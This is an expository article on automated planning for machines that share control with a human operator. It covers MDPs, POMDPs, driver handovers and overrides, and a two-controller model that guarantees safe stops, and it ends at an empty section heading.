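# Planning for a human in the loop: why automated planning struggles when an operator may take over control

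## Planning, and what it means for a person to take over

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can choose actions by reasoning about their consequences. Such a program, called a planner, starts from a description of the present situation, a list of possible actions with their effects, and a goal. It then searches for a way to reach the goal using those actions. Aiello and Georgievski (2024), in *Introduction to AI Planning*, trace the field to about 1966 and the wish to give a wheeled robot, Shakey, some autonomy. STRIPS, the planner that the Stanford Research Institute developed for Shakey in 1971, worked out how the robot should move between locations and push objects.

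The robot Shakey carried out its own plans, and Zilberstein (2015) observes in *Building Strong Semi-Autonomous Systems* that planning has historically aimed at plans for autonomous agents to execute. Many machines now in use do only part of a task and need an operator, a person who can control the machine, such as a driver, a remote assistant or the user of a software agent. The operator may take control when the machine requests it, fail to do so, or take control without a request. A planner for such a machine therefore has to reason about what the operator might do, as well as about the machine and its surroundings.

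### A car that can drive itself on some roads

Suppose a car has to reach an address in another town. It can drive itself on the motorway, but a person has to drive on the local roads. Wray's *Abstractions in Reasoning for Long-Term Autonomy* (2019) develops a planning model for this problem on real street maps. Cars with a limited ability of this kind already exist. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, updated in May 2026, describes a technology that drives the car in place of the driver on motorway-type roads. According to *ALKS*, a page by the Dutch vehicle authority RDW, the first version of the international rules for this technology covered speeds up to 60 km/h in a single lane. A later version raised the limit to 130 km/h and allowed lane changes.

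The planner needs a description of the car's situation, called a state. In the route problem, a state consists of the junction the car has reached and who is driving. An action specifies which road to take next and who should drive on it. Each action has a cost, which here is the time spent on the road. The goal is any state in which the car is at the destination.

If every action worked as intended, a list of instructions would be enough: join the motorway, leave at the third exit, give the driver the wheel, turn left. Classical planning deals with this case. Its assumptions, as listed by Aiello and Georgievski, include a finite set of states, a fully known initial state, actions with exactly one outcome each, and a world that changes only through the planner's own actions. A plan is then an ordered sequence of actions. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) notes that a machine that knows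 where it starts and what each action does loses nothing by ignoring what happens along the way.

The list of instructions has no next step if the driver does not take the wheel at the third exit. To cover both outcomes, the planner needs a policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation the planner distinguishes, including those it is meant to avoid.

### Markov decision processes

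The Markov decision process, or MDP, is the standard model for finding policies when actions have uncertain effects. Wray defines it as a tuple ⟨S, A, T, R⟩. S is a finite set of states and A is a finite set of actions. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′, and R(s, a) is the immediate reward for taking a in s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects what happens next. If a driver grows less alert during a long motorway stretch, the state has to include some information about alertness, or the probabilities will be wrong.

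The value of a state, V(s), is the total reward that the machine can expect from that state onwards if it acts as well as possible. Values obey an equation named after Richard Bellman, who worked out the theory in the 1950s:

V(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

The value V of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the average value of the states that may follow, weighted by their probabilities. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes later rewards count for less. The equation defines V in terms of itself, so a program can solve it by starting with arbitrary values and applying the equation to every state repeatedly, and the values converge to the only solution. The best policy takes the action that achieves the maximum in each state.

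A journey has a destination, and a driver cares about the total time until arrival, so a close relative of the MDP suits the route problem better. A stochastic shortest path problem is an MDP that minimises the expected cost of reaching a goal. It replaces rewards with costs C(s, a), drops the discount, and adds an initial state and a goal state that costs nothing and that the machine never leaves. The equation becomes

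V(s) = minₐ [ C(s, a) + Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) V(s′) ]

Suppose the car is driving itself and reaches a junction. If it stays on the motorway, it will arrive in m minutes. A local road would take only k minutes, but the driver would have to drive it. With probability p, the driver takes the wheel in time. Otherwise, the car pulls over and waits w minutes for the driver to take over. The expected time by the local road is k + (1 − p)w, and the equation takes the smaller of this and m. Turning off is worthwhile only when (1 − p)w is less than m − k, the time the local road saves if the driver takes the wheel in time. The planner can get m and k from a map, but p and w depend on the driver.

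The model also requires that the journey can end. Wray, following the usual theory, assumes that at least one policy reaches the goal with probability 1, and that every policy without this property has infinite expected cost. The second condition ensures that leaving the car at the roadside forever is never the best policy. The first is harder to assume when a person is involved. If every route ends on a local road and the driver might never take the wheel, no policy reaches the goal with probability 1.

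### When part of the state is hidden

So far we have assumed that the planner knows the state. It can tell which junction the car is at from a map and a positioning system, but it cannot directly observe whether the driver is tired. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) handles such hidden facts by adding to the MDP a set of observations Ω and a function O(a, s′, ω), which gives the probability of observing ω after action a has led to state s′.

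Since the planner cannot see the state, it keeps a belief: a probability for each state that might be the true one. After action a and observation ω, it revises the belief b to a new belief b′ by Bayes' rule:

b′(s′) = O(a, s′, ω) Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(ω | b, a)

The sum gives the predicted probability of each state after the action. The factor O then gives more weight to states that fit the observation and less to the others, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

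Wray's example concerns driver fatigue. At each step an attentive driver has a probability of 0.1 of becoming tired, a tired driver stays tired, and a sensor such as an eye tracker reports the driver's condition correctly with probability 0.75. If the planner starts out certain that the driver is attentive, then one step later, before any reading, its belief that the driver is tired is 0.1. If the sensor reports fatigue, the belief rises to 0.075/(0.075 + 0.225), or 0.25. The driver is still probably attentive, because false alarms are more common than correct reports of fatigue at this stage. A second report of fatigue at the next step raises the belief to about 0.59.

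A POMDP policy assigns actions to beliefs rather than states, so it can keep the planned exit at 25% and stay on the motorway at 59%. The planner has to remember only the belief, because a reading adds nothing more once the belief has been updated to include it.

This extra realism makes planning harder to compute. An MDP is tractable in the number of its states, but that number grows exponentially with the number of features in the description. Wray notes that the general problem is undecidable for POMDPs without a time limit, meaning that no algorithm can solve every case exactly. In practice, programs compute approximate policies, often by planning only a limited number of steps ahead.

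### The assumption that usually survives

Classical planning in the strict sense assumes a known state, certain effects and a single actor. Planning under uncertainty relaxes the first two assumptions. *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence* (2018) classifies MDPs as having uncertain effects but a visible state, and partially observable problems as requiring policies over beliefs. *Plansformer* (2022) lists the single actor among the features of the most basic formulation and mentions multiple agents as a possible extension, but an ordinary MDP or POMDP still has one decision-maker, whose policy chooses all the actions.

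Aiello and Georgievski's notes explain what a state is with a small example that also shows what this can mean for a person. A resident is inside a locked house without the keys, and the goal is for the resident to be outside with them. Some actions, such as opening the door, are operations of a device. The resident performs others, such as picking up the keys and leaving. The planner puts both kinds in one list and returns the plan "get the keys, open the door, leave". The plan depends on the resident picking up the keys just as it depends on the door opening.

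An MDP can do somewhat better, since it can give the resident a probability of picking up the keys, as the route example gave the driver a probability p of taking the wheel. But this makes the person part of the environment, like traffic or weather. The model does not represent a person who has aims, sees things the machine does not, and chooses actions for their own reasons.

Some models have more than one decision-maker. Zilberstein points to the DEC-POMDP, which extends the POMDP to a team whose members each act on their own observations, but thinks substantial modelling and computational problems remain before such work could be used for machines with operators. Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein's *Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* explicitly models both the agent and the human as controllers of one decision process.

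### Machines that need a person

Zilberstein calls a system semi-autonomous if it can operate by itself under some conditions but may require human intervention to achieve its assigned goals. An autonomous system makes and executes its plans without human help, even when something unexpected happens. By this standard, many machines that people call autonomous are only semi-autonomous. A robot vacuum cleaner needs help when it gets stuck in a corner, has to reach another floor, or develops a sensor fault that requires a technician. The Mars rover Curiosity stops when it meets certain difficulties, such as high resistance in its wheels, and waits for engineers on Earth to send a new plan. The definition of semi-autonomous covers such machines whether or not their planners include any information about the help that people can give.

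Zilberstein gives three reasons why a machine might need a person, and each corresponds to a different part of the formal model.

- **The person may perceive more.** A driver can tell a plastic bag blowing across the road, which the car may ignore, from a police officer signalling traffic to stop. In a POMDP this is a difference in observations, and so in the beliefs that the two parties hold.
- **The person may have actions that the machine lacks.** Someone can carry the vacuum cleaner upstairs. The set A is larger with the person than without.
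- **The person may be more competent at an action that both can perform.** Zilberstein's example is removing a stuck light bulb without breaking it. The action is the same, but the probabilities T of its outcomes differ.

In the route problem, the second reason applies most clearly, because the car has no safe way to drive on a local road. But the reasons overlap in practice. A car may be unable to use a road because its sensors cannot interpret what happens there. A planner that records only "cannot drive here" leaves out that the driver might have solved the problem just by telling the car about the plastic bag.

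The definition excludes mixed-initiative planning and accident-prevention systems. In mixed-initiative planning, people and software build a plan together, as NASA's engineers did with the MAPGEN system for Mars rovers, whereas in a semi-autonomous system they share the execution of the plan. Accident-prevention systems, such as those that detect an unintended lane departure, may briefly take control from a driver in an emergency, but Zilberstein is concerned with machines that transfer control as part of normal operation.

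### Handovers and overrides

*Human factors of transitions in automated driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) classifies changes of control in cars by who initiates the change, who is in control afterwards, and whether the change is optional or mandatory. The first two criteria separate the cases that matter most to a planner. Takeover here means any moment when the operator gains control. A handover is a takeover that the machine requests and prepares, for instance because the motorway is about to end. An override is a takeover that the machine did not request, for instance when the driver switches off the cruise control because they feel like driving, or grabs the wheel on noticing a fault that the car has not detected.

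UN Regulation No. 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, covers both. According to the copy provided by the automotive information service MarkLines, the regulation sets requirements for handing the driving task to the driver safely. The system must be able to stop the car if the driver does not respond appropriately, and the driver must be able to override the system at any time.

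Published research uses "take-over" and "handover" inconsistently. Maggi, Romano and colleagues (2022), in *When terminology hinders research*, reviewed more than 300 papers on automated driving and traced the confusion to 73 of them. Some used "take-over" for the driver's part in a change of control, some as a synonym for "handover", and others for changes of control in general. Maggi and colleagues prefer to use the two words for parallel processes within every transition, with one party handing over while the other takes over. They separately name the "initiator", who requests the change, and the "receiver" of the request. Their scheme describes a single transition well, but for planning it is more useful to distinguish takeovers that the machine requested from those it did not, because a planner can choose the time and place of a handover but not of an override.

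Lu and colleagues also point out that a driver who initiates a change of control is usually prepared to drive, while a driver who receives control from the car may not be, so the car has to make sure that the driver is able to drive and help them get ready. However, drivers sometimes take control by accident or at a bad moment. Lu and colleagues classify only changes of control that succeeded, to avoid arguments about what an attempt was meant to achieve. A planner has to account for failed attempts too. In the route example, the only reason to avoid the short cut was the term (1 − p)w, the delay from handovers that fail.

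## Which planning assumptions fail when a person shares control

The car in the route problem can compare the short cut with the motorway only because its model includes a driver who may or may not take the wheel. Planners developed for machines that work alone have no such person in their models. Yet most increasingly autonomous systems need one. *Competence-Aware Systems for Long-Term Autonomy* (2020) describes the vast majority of them, including service robots and vehicles, as semi-autonomous.

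Six common planning assumptions cause problems when an operator shares control: that the machine is the only actor, that its own actions determine what it can reach, that whoever executes the plan follows it, that the executor's ability is fixed and known, that control changes instantly, and that communication is not an action.

### Plans that leave the person out

Zilberstein calls a semi-autonomous system type I if its planning leaves out possible human interventions, and type II if its planning includes them and the uncertainty about what people will do. People can still help a type I system, but its model doesn't represent their help. Zilberstein thinks many existing "autonomous" systems are type I.

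Suppose a robot and a worker are assembling a table. The robot plans to fetch a leg and attach it, but the worker attaches that leg while the robot is away. In the robot's model, only the robot can attach legs, so it comes back and tries to fit another leg in the same place. *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* (2026) reports that most planning frameworks assume a controllable workspace, and that in real assembly work an unexpected human action can leave the planner working from an outdated state. The error carries over into later steps, and a person often has to correct it by hand.

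A type I planner is also wrong about which goals are possible, because it searches only the machine's own actions. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has to clean both floors of a house but cannot climb stairs. A type I planner finds no plan, even though someone in the house could carry the robot upstairs. A better planner would have the robot clean the ground floor, ask someone to carry it upstairs, and then clean the upper floor.

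Even if a type I planner detects that it cannot finish alone, it cannot tell whether help would be enough. Zilberstein defines a dead end as a state from which the system can no longer reach its goal, even with human intervention. Any other state is live. A Mars rover that has stopped because its wheels are hard to turn is in a live state if its battery is charged and its radio works, since engineers may find a way to free it. If it runs down its battery and cannot recharge, it is in a dead end. The rover cannot reach its goal by its own actions in either state, so a planner that considers only those actions has no reason to prefer one to the other, and it might use the last of the battery trying to turn the wheels.

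The Curiosity rover avoids this by waiting for its engineers in a "safe mode". According to Zilberstein, a rover in this mode keeps its battery charged and stays in contact with the control centre. The designers built in these precautions because they knew that help might arrive. A type I system cannot guarantee through its own reasoning that it will stay in a live state. Its designers may be able to show that it will, but only for the situations they thought of.

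A type II system can sometimes work with a simple model of people. Zilberstein suggests that a vacuum cleaner could text its owner, "please move me to floor 2", and wait. Including this one intervention in its model makes the upper floor reachable. The owner may take hours to respond, and Zilberstein calls a type II system strong if it always stays safe under its model of such delays, and weak otherwise.

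### Plans that take the person's part for granted

A planner that includes the operator can still be wrong about what the operator will do. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025), a review of the field, describes an early example, the Human-Aware Task Planner. Its plans respected social rules, but it assumed that the human shared the robot's goal and would follow the plan, so it did not allow for changes to the plan during execution.

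In the route problem, a planner with this assumption might have the driver take the local roads straight to the address and then have the car park itself. If the driver stops at a supermarket on the way, the plan has no next step. A later extension of the Human-Aware Task Planner represents human decisions as branches, so the robot has a policy for the different choices a person might make.

A planner can also use a wrong estimate of how well the operator will perform. Suppose the motorway takes 40 minutes and the local road takes 25 but requires a handover, and the car waits 30 minutes at the roadside if the handover fails. If the driver takes the wheel in time with probability 0.8, the expected time by the local road is 25 + 0.2 × 30 = 31 minutes, and the car should turn off. If the probability falls to 0.4, the expected time rises to 43 minutes and the car should stay on the motorway,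 but a planner that still uses 0.8 will turn off.

This probability can change for many reasons. Zilberstein points out that people learn over time, sometimes a great deal from little experience, and that even highly competent people make mistakes or respond late because they have other things to think about. Skills can also decline. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper about AI agents, argues that extended use of AI systems degrades the cognitive abilities people need to oversee them. If something similar happened to drivers, the planner's own decisions would gradually make its estimate of the driver wrong, because the driver would get less practice the more often the planner chose the motorway.

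### Requests that come too late

A driver might need ten seconds to put down a phone, look at the road and take the wheel. At 110 km/h, the car travels about 300 metres in that time, so it will miss the exit if the planner waits until then to ask. This delay is missing from a planner's model if each action only specifies who drives on the next road, because the driver is then modelled as in control as soon as that road begins. In such a model, asking before the exit has no benefit, and if the model also penalizes demands on the driver's attention, asking early makes the plan score worse.

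Adding a fixed ten-second delay to the model would help, but how long people take to switch tasks depends on what they were doing and how tired they are. The planner may therefore need more information about the driver, which also takes time to gather.

*Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, 2026) gives the example of a driver watching a film when the car comes to unfamiliar roadworks. The car asks the driver to stop the film and check the road. The driver looks up briefly and answers, "I'm ready." The driver may understand the situation and be able to take over, but the reply may only express confidence in the car or a willingness to cooperate. The car could ask which lane is open. A correct answer would be better evidence of readiness, but the question takes up attention the driver may need for the manoeuvre, and the car keeps moving while they talk.

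If one program chooses what to ask the driver and another chooses the speed, the car may reach the roadworks before the driver has answered. Feng therefore proposes planning messages and driving actions together. The planner would decide what evidence it needs, how long it can wait, and what the car should do if the answer is unclear or never comes. It is not yet known whether this works better than designing the two parts separately, and Feng recommends comparing the two approaches with the same sensors and the same amount of time.

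### A planner that asks for attention in advance

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy* (Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2010) had already made requests for the operator's attention part of the plan. Its model, called a mixed Markov decision process (MI-MDP), combines an MDP for the machine with one for the operator. Both have the same states and rewards, but each has its own actions and transition probabilities.

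A state in the combined model is a pair (s, i), where s describes the machine and its surroundings and i is the operator's level of attention, from 0 to n. Attention can rise by only one level at a time, and the operator can control the machine only at level n. The machine can take control back at any time.

An action is also a pair, (x, y). The first part, x, is what the party in control does next, such as moving to another location. The second part, y, is a request to raise, lower or maintain the operator's attention. A robot can therefore keep moving while it asks for help. The reward is

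R((s, i), (x, y)) = R(s) − Cost(x, y, i)

so the planner has to weigh the benefits of attention against its cost. A separate probability, Tₗ(i′, i, y), describes how likely attention is to change from i to i′ after request y. It allows for operators who refuse the request or are too busy to respond. With these definitions, standard MDP algorithms can compute the best policy.

Such a planner asks for the operator's attention early because some requests may fail. Suppose the operator can take control once their attention reaches level 2, attention starts at 0, and each request has a probability of 0.5 of raising it by one level. A robot three moves from difficult ground can make three requests on the way, and the chance that at least two succeed is 0.5. If it starts asking five moves away, the chance rises to about 0.81, but the operator may spend longer watching a robot that does not yet need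 help. The best time to start depends on how important it is to save the operator's attention and how dangerous it is for the robot to enter the difficult ground alone.

Mouaddib and colleagues implemented the model for a robot in a 7 × 7 grid where some cells were hard to navigate. The robot had to take pictures at three locations. It sent requests over Wi-Fi to a graphic interface, where the operator could acknowledge or ignore them. In a demonstration, a real Koala robot navigated open areas by itself and asked for assistance in messy ones. The two-page paper gives no measurements of the time or effort saved.

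The operator does not have to follow the plan's recommendations and can hand control straight back. Since the solution is a policy, the robot can continue from whatever state results. But the model still treats the operator's skill as fixed and known, and the operator's attentiveness as observable to the planner.

### Treating the person as noise

A planner may not need to represent the operator. It could treat people as a source of random changes in the environment, make a plan that ignores those changes, and replan whenever something unexpected happens. This approach has worked on standard test problems, and a planner that ignored probabilities and replanned after surprises won the probabilistic contest at the 2004 international planning competition.

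Replanning can also work well with people. *DECAF* (2024) presents a framework for furniture assembly by a person and a robot working on the same piece. It treats the person as uncontrollable and plans only for the robot. If the person switches tasks partway through, the robot reschedules its own work. This approach is reasonable when a surprise causes little more than some waiting and the robot has time to compute a new plan. It also helps if surprises are rare, because the robot may otherwise spend much of its time replanning.

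Replanning works much less well when a surprise can lead to a dead end. In the "climber" problem, written by Thiébaux and Little (2008), a person is stuck on a roof after their ladder has fallen. If they call for help, someone will certainly put the ladder back up. If they climb down without it, they may fall and die. The accompanying story gives this a 50–50 chance, while the code sets the probability at 0.4. With the code's figure, a planner that considers only the most likely outcome of each action treats the climb as successful, so it has no reason to call for help first. Replanning is impossible after a fatal fall. A planner that solves the problem as an MDP would call for help, because it accounts for the possible fall beforehand.

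Chrpa and Karpas (2024), in *On Verifying and Generating Robust Plans for Planning Tasks with Exogenous Events*, make the same criticism of replanning, using the example of a ship running over an underwater vehicle. They study "robust" plans, which succeed whatever outside events occur. To check a plan, they work out every state that events could produce from the initial state, and do this again after each action. The plan is robust if each action is possible in every state that could precede it and the goal holds in every state that could follow the last action.

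A robust plan can protect a machine from people's actions, but it cannot rely on their help. Chrpa and Karpas prove that every robust plan must also work when no event happens, because the definition allows for any possible sequence of events, including none. If being carried upstairs is an event, the vacuum cleaner has no robust plan for cleaning the upper floor. *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilat, 2020) describes a related method that moves the machine between safe states and limits the number of consecutive unsafe actions. This makes dead ends easier to avoid, but a machine in a safe state may still need to ask someone for help.

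Replanning also works badly when a car needs to ask the driver early to take over. If the car replans only after the driver has failed to take the wheel, it may already have left the motorway. *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, a tutorial by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux that uses a rover as its example, lists "lost opportunities" among the problems of replanning, along with safety, dead ends and the processing power it needs.

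*Planning with External Events* (2013) describes a way for the planner to plan ahead while still treating the driver as noise. Each event has conditions that make it possible and a single, fixed probability of occurring in each time step. If the event is "the driver takes the wheel" and its probability is 0.1 per second, the driver responds after ten seconds on average, but in about 35% of cases has still not responded by then.

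If this probability is the same whether or not the car has issued a request, issuing one does not improve the plan. The designer can fix this by making a request one of the event's conditions. An early request can then improve the plan, but the designer must estimate how soon a driver responds to it. That estimate is already a simple operator model, which makes the car a type II system. The model would need more detail to distinguish a driver watching a film from one watching the road.

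### When a type I system is good enough

The best argument for leaving the operator out of the plan is that an operator model can be wrong. In the example with the 40-minute motorway, a type I car that cannot plan for local roads stays on the motorway and arrives in 40 minutes. A type II car that uses the correct probability of 0.8 has an expected time of 31 minutes. But if the true probability is 0.4 and the car still uses 0.8, its expected time is 43 minutes, three minutes longer than the type I car's.

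Such mistakes are hard to avoid. Zilberstein notes that no complete operational models of human cognition exist, so designers have to rely largely on experience. *Intuitive Programming, Adaptive Task Planning, and Dynamic Role Allocation in Human-Robot Collaboration* likewise states that MDPs depend on precise models of people and environments, which are difficult to obtain. It also describes a simpler arrangement, planHRC, in which a robot manipulates a jointed object. If an action does not have the expected effect, the system asks a person to complete the step and then continues with its plan. The designers have to specify when the system asks for help, but they can do so without predicting how the person will respond.

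*Human-Modeling in Sequential Decision-Making* (Tulli, Vasileiou and Sreedharan, 2024) found that researchers often build fixed assumptions about people into a system to avoid modelling them explicitly. It describes this approach as limiting but effective in the situations studied. A type I system with a few rules for stopping and asking is a sensible choice if it rarely needs help and can wait safely as long as necessary. A rover in safe mode can often wait that long, but a car whose motorway is about to end has less time and cannot delay estimating whether the driver will respond.

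### Whether current planners still make these assumptions

Researchers have built planners that avoid some of these assumptions. *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024), for example, describes a planner that treats the human as uncontrollable and keeps separate estimates of what the human and the robot believe. If the person leaves the room, the robot can choose when to tell them what it has done, or postpone an action until they are back to see it.

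But such planners do not seem to be the norm. Tulli and colleagues observe that many AI systems are first designed as single-agent systems, and that human interaction is often an afterthought. They reviewed 46 papers published between 2020 and 2023 at four AI conferences. Most modelled what people know, and only a few modelled how people reason from that knowledge. Because they searched for work on modelling humans, their review cannot show how many planners ignore people altogether.

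In robotics, *HINT-Plan* (2026) describes recent progress on human-aware task planning as very limited. One earlier method it discusses, GG-LLM, uses a language model to predict a person's next activity so that the robot can keep out of the way. This reduced unwanted interactions, but it doesn't consider tasks that the person and robot could do together. According to *HINT-Plan*, recent methods still generally treat people mainly as constraints to avoid, rather than as agents with goals of their own. The paper proposes an alternative, which is some reason for it to emphasise these gaps.

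Similar problems now affect software agents based on language models. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (Mirsky, Sreedharan, Zilberstein and colleagues, 2026) notes that the outcome a user wants is often much more explicit than the agent's authority. An agent may have to act, ask, wait, interrupt, refuse or transfer control, sometimes while earlier actions are still under way. Asking a person achieves little if they lack the context, time or expertise to answer. The report adds that research on adjustable autonomy has long studied these decisions, and that existing methods for transferring control already account for delays, coordination costs and the quality of each party's decisions. To apply these methods to current agents, designers would also have to model what the agent's tools might do, which actions it can undo, what it has permission to do, and whether the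 user is available.

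## A planning model with two controllers, and what it can guarantee

A planner has to track who has control in order to decide when to hand it over. An ordinary MDP could record this in the state, but its single transition function would mix what the driver can do, what the car can do and whether a handover works. Wray and colleagues' model separates these three. It has a set of controllers, I, which contains at least the machine and the operator, and it differs from an ordinary planning model in four ways.

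- A state is a pair (s, i), where s describes the machine and its surroundings and i is whoever is in control.
- An action is a pair (a, j), where a is what to do next and j is who should be in control afterwards.
- Each controller i has its own transition function, Tᵢ(s, a, s′), because a driver and a car may get different results from the same action.
- A control transfer function, ρ(s, i, j, i′), gives the probability that i′ ends up in control when i tries to pass control to j.

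The transition function of the whole system combines these parts:

T((s, i), (a, j), (s′, i′)) =

- Tᵢ(s, a, s′), if i = j = i′
- Tᵢ(s, a, s′) · ρ(s, i, j, i′), if i ≠ j
- 0, otherwise

If the current controller means to keep control, i and j are the same, and the outcome depends only on how well that controller performs the action. If it tries to pass control on, the model multiplies the probability of reaching s′ by the probability that i′ takes over. Suppose a car on the last stretch of motorway is certain to reach the exit and asks the driver to take over there. If the driver does so with probability 0.8 and the car otherwise pulls over, the next state is (exit, driver) with probability 0.8 and (exit, parked) with 0.2.

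Tᵢ always belongs to the controller who starts the step, even when control changes hands at the end of it, so the car has to complete the handover on a road it can still drive. This avoids the flaw in planners that treat the driver as in control as soon as a local road begins.

The model assigns zero probability to any change of control that the current controller did not seek, so it treats an override, such as a driver grabbing the wheel unasked, as impossible. The planner may still have an action for the resulting state, since a handover could also have led there, but it cannot prepare for the override or weigh its consequences in advance. A model that allows overrides has to give them a positive probability.

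The model also requires exactly one controller at a time, whereas control of a real car can pass more gradually. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (Shehmar, Taylor and Hashemi, 2025) describes a method that shifts authority from the car to the driver based on elapsed time and how closely the driver follows the intended path. In lane-change tests with a person at the controls, this led to smaller deviations and less effort for the driver than conventional strategies. A route planner can usually ignore the gradual transfer because it plans in whole roads, but it has to choose a moment at which to count the driver as in control.

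### Minutes for the route, seconds for the handover

A planner could in principle model every second of every possible handover together with the route. For Pittsburgh, the smallest city map that Wray and colleagues used, this would have multiplied the number of states by 387, to about 76,000, and the driver's condition would have been hidden in many of them.

Wray and colleagues therefore split the problem into two levels. They solve a stochastic shortest path problem to choose the roads and who should drive on them. They solve a separate POMDP to choose the messages to the driver, and get ρ from simulated runs of that POMDP. The time available for a handover is the time the car spends on the road where it takes place, so the same driver can be likely to take over on a long approach road but unlikely to on a short slip road.

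### Choosing a route when the driver may not respond

Suppose the car is driving itself and reaches a junction x. The short route takes 10 minutes but needs a handover, which succeeds with probability p. If the handover fails, the car stops and the driver takes over 20 minutes later. The long route takes 18 minutes and needs nobody. The value of the present state is then

V(x, car) = min [ 18, 10 + 20(1 − p) ]

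The short route wins only when 20(1 − p) is less than 8, which means that p must exceed 0.6.

| p | Short route (minutes) | Best choice (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 22 | 18 |
| 0.6 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 14 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 10 |

A planner that assumes a perfect driver always takes the short route, and pays 22 minutes on average if p is really 0.4.

The same equation gives the time saved by a better handover. If clearer warnings raised p from 0.4 to 0.8, the best expected time would fall from 18 minutes to 14. Raising p from 0.4 to 0.6 saves nothing, because the planner stays on the long route, but each further increase of 0.1 saves 2 minutes. A designer who tested only a small increase in p below 0.6 could wrongly conclude that warnings make no difference to journey times.

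The better route also depends on the wait after a failure. If the wait were 60 minutes instead of 20, p would have to exceed about 0.87 for the short route to be worth taking. If it were under 8 minutes, the short route would be better however unreliable the driver was.

### Live states in the two-controller model

Zilberstein defines a dead end as a state from which the goal is out of reach even with human help. This can be hard to check, because it may require searching every possible future. Wray and colleagues use a simpler test. A capability function, ψ(s), lists the controllers able to act in s, and the state (s, i), where i is the controller in charge, is live if i is on the list. At a junction that leads only to local roads, the list contains the driver but not the car, so the state is live only when the driver is in control.

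In the vehicle model, "parked" counts as a third controller, which can safely do nothing at any junction, and only the driver can end the wait.

The model also requires every goal state to be live and allows no action to lead from a non-live state to a live one. Every non-live state is therefore a dead end. This assumption is pessimistic, since a real driver might take the wheel a second after the car entered a local road by mistake, but it lets the planner identify these dead ends by checking ψ, without a search.

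A policy is strong if, from any live state, every sequence of events with a positive probability keeps the system in live states. Even a one-in-a-million chance of leaving them makes the policy weak. In the route example, a policy of turning off and driving on even if the driver does not respond is weak, while a policy of pulling over instead is strong. Wray and colleagues call a whole system strong if its optimal policy is strong, so a system whose optimal policy involves some danger is not strong, even if a safer policy exists.

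### Why the guarantee holds

Wray and colleagues show that their vehicle model is strong. The proof depends on what happens in the last moments of a handover.

A handover can end in success, with the driver in control; in an abort, with the car pulling over; or in failure, with the time used up and the car still driving towards a road it cannot use. Each message to the driver carries a small penalty, and failure carries a very large one. Aborting early is also penalised, to prevent needless aborts, but aborting at the last time step is free. At that step, another message would add a penalty and might lead to failure, so aborting is better however likely the driver is to respond. The program tracks how much time is left, so it always aborts in time, and the probability of failure under ρ is zero.

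From every live state, some policy reaches the destination with probability 1, so the planner never has to accept a dead end. If the driver is in control, they can drive to the destination, because the map connects every junction to every other. If the car is parked, it can keep asking the driver to take over, and each request has some chance of success. If the driver responds with probability 0.05 in any given minute, the average wait is 20 minutes, as in the route example. The chance that the car is still waiting after an hour is then about 5%, and it approaches zero over time. If the car is driving itself, it can request a handover, after which either the driver is in control or the car is parked.

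The part of the guarantee that says the car will abort in time does not depend on an accurate estimate of the driver's attention. If the planner uses a p of 0.8 when the true value is 0.4, the car will take the short route, stop more often than expected and arrive after 22 minutes on average instead of 14, but it will not drive itself onto a local road.

The guarantee depends on a safe stop always being available, which Wray and colleagues state as an assumption. The model lets the car pull over at any junction without risk. A real car may be in a tunnel or on a bridge with no hard shoulder, and a stationary car can be a hazard. If safe stops failed even once in a thousand attempts, a planner that accounted for those failures would no longer have a strong policy on any route that might need a stop. A designer could respond by marking the places where the car can stop and making the car settle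 the handover before it passes the last one.

It also depends on the driver responding eventually. A driver who has fallen ill may never take the wheel. By Zilberstein's definition, the parked car is then in a dead end unless someone else comes to help. The two-controller model still classifies its state as live, because the car is safely at the roadside. Waiting may also be riskier for other machines. If a robot's battery runs down while it waits, its state must include the battery level, or the planner will treat an indefinite wait as safe.

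Finally, ψ includes the driver at every junction, so a drowsy driver who takes the wheel and drifts out of the lane remains in the live states. The guarantee covers only whether the party in control is listed as able to act, and the list does not account for how well the driver is driving at the time.

### Putting safety first and cost second

A planner could discourage dead ends by giving them a large but finite penalty. Suppose the short route takes 10 minutes and has a 0.001 probability of ending in a dead end, while the long route takes 18 minutes and has no such risk. If the penalty is D minutes, the short route's expected total is about 10 + 0.001D minutes, and the planner takes it whenever D is below 8,000. With D set to 5,000, the planner takes the risk to save 8 minutes, a trade-off the designer may not have noticed making when choosing D.

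Making D infinite solves this problem, since the planner then chooses the long route. But if every route carries some risk, every policy has infinite expected cost, and the planner has no basis for preferring a small risk to a large one.

Lexicographic optimisation avoids both difficulties by ranking the objectives, much as a dictionary orders words by their first letter before looking at the second. The planner first finds the set of safest policies and then the cheapest policy in that set:

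Π₁ = the policies that minimise Pr(reaching a dead end)

π* = the policy in Π₁ that minimises expected cost

No saving in time can compensate for a higher probability of a dead end. The second step also rules out leaving the car parked forever if an equally safe policy reaches the destination.

If the ranking is applied strictly, the planner would accept an hour's detour to reduce a risk from two in a billion to one in a billion. A designer can allow some slack by letting Π₁ include policies whose risk is within a chosen distance of the minimum. This brings back a trade-off between safety and time, but the designer now has to state it as a probability. In a system with a strong policy, the minimum risk is zero and no slack is needed. The planner can discard every action that might lead out of the live states and minimise travel time using the remaining actions.

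### Routes in ten cities

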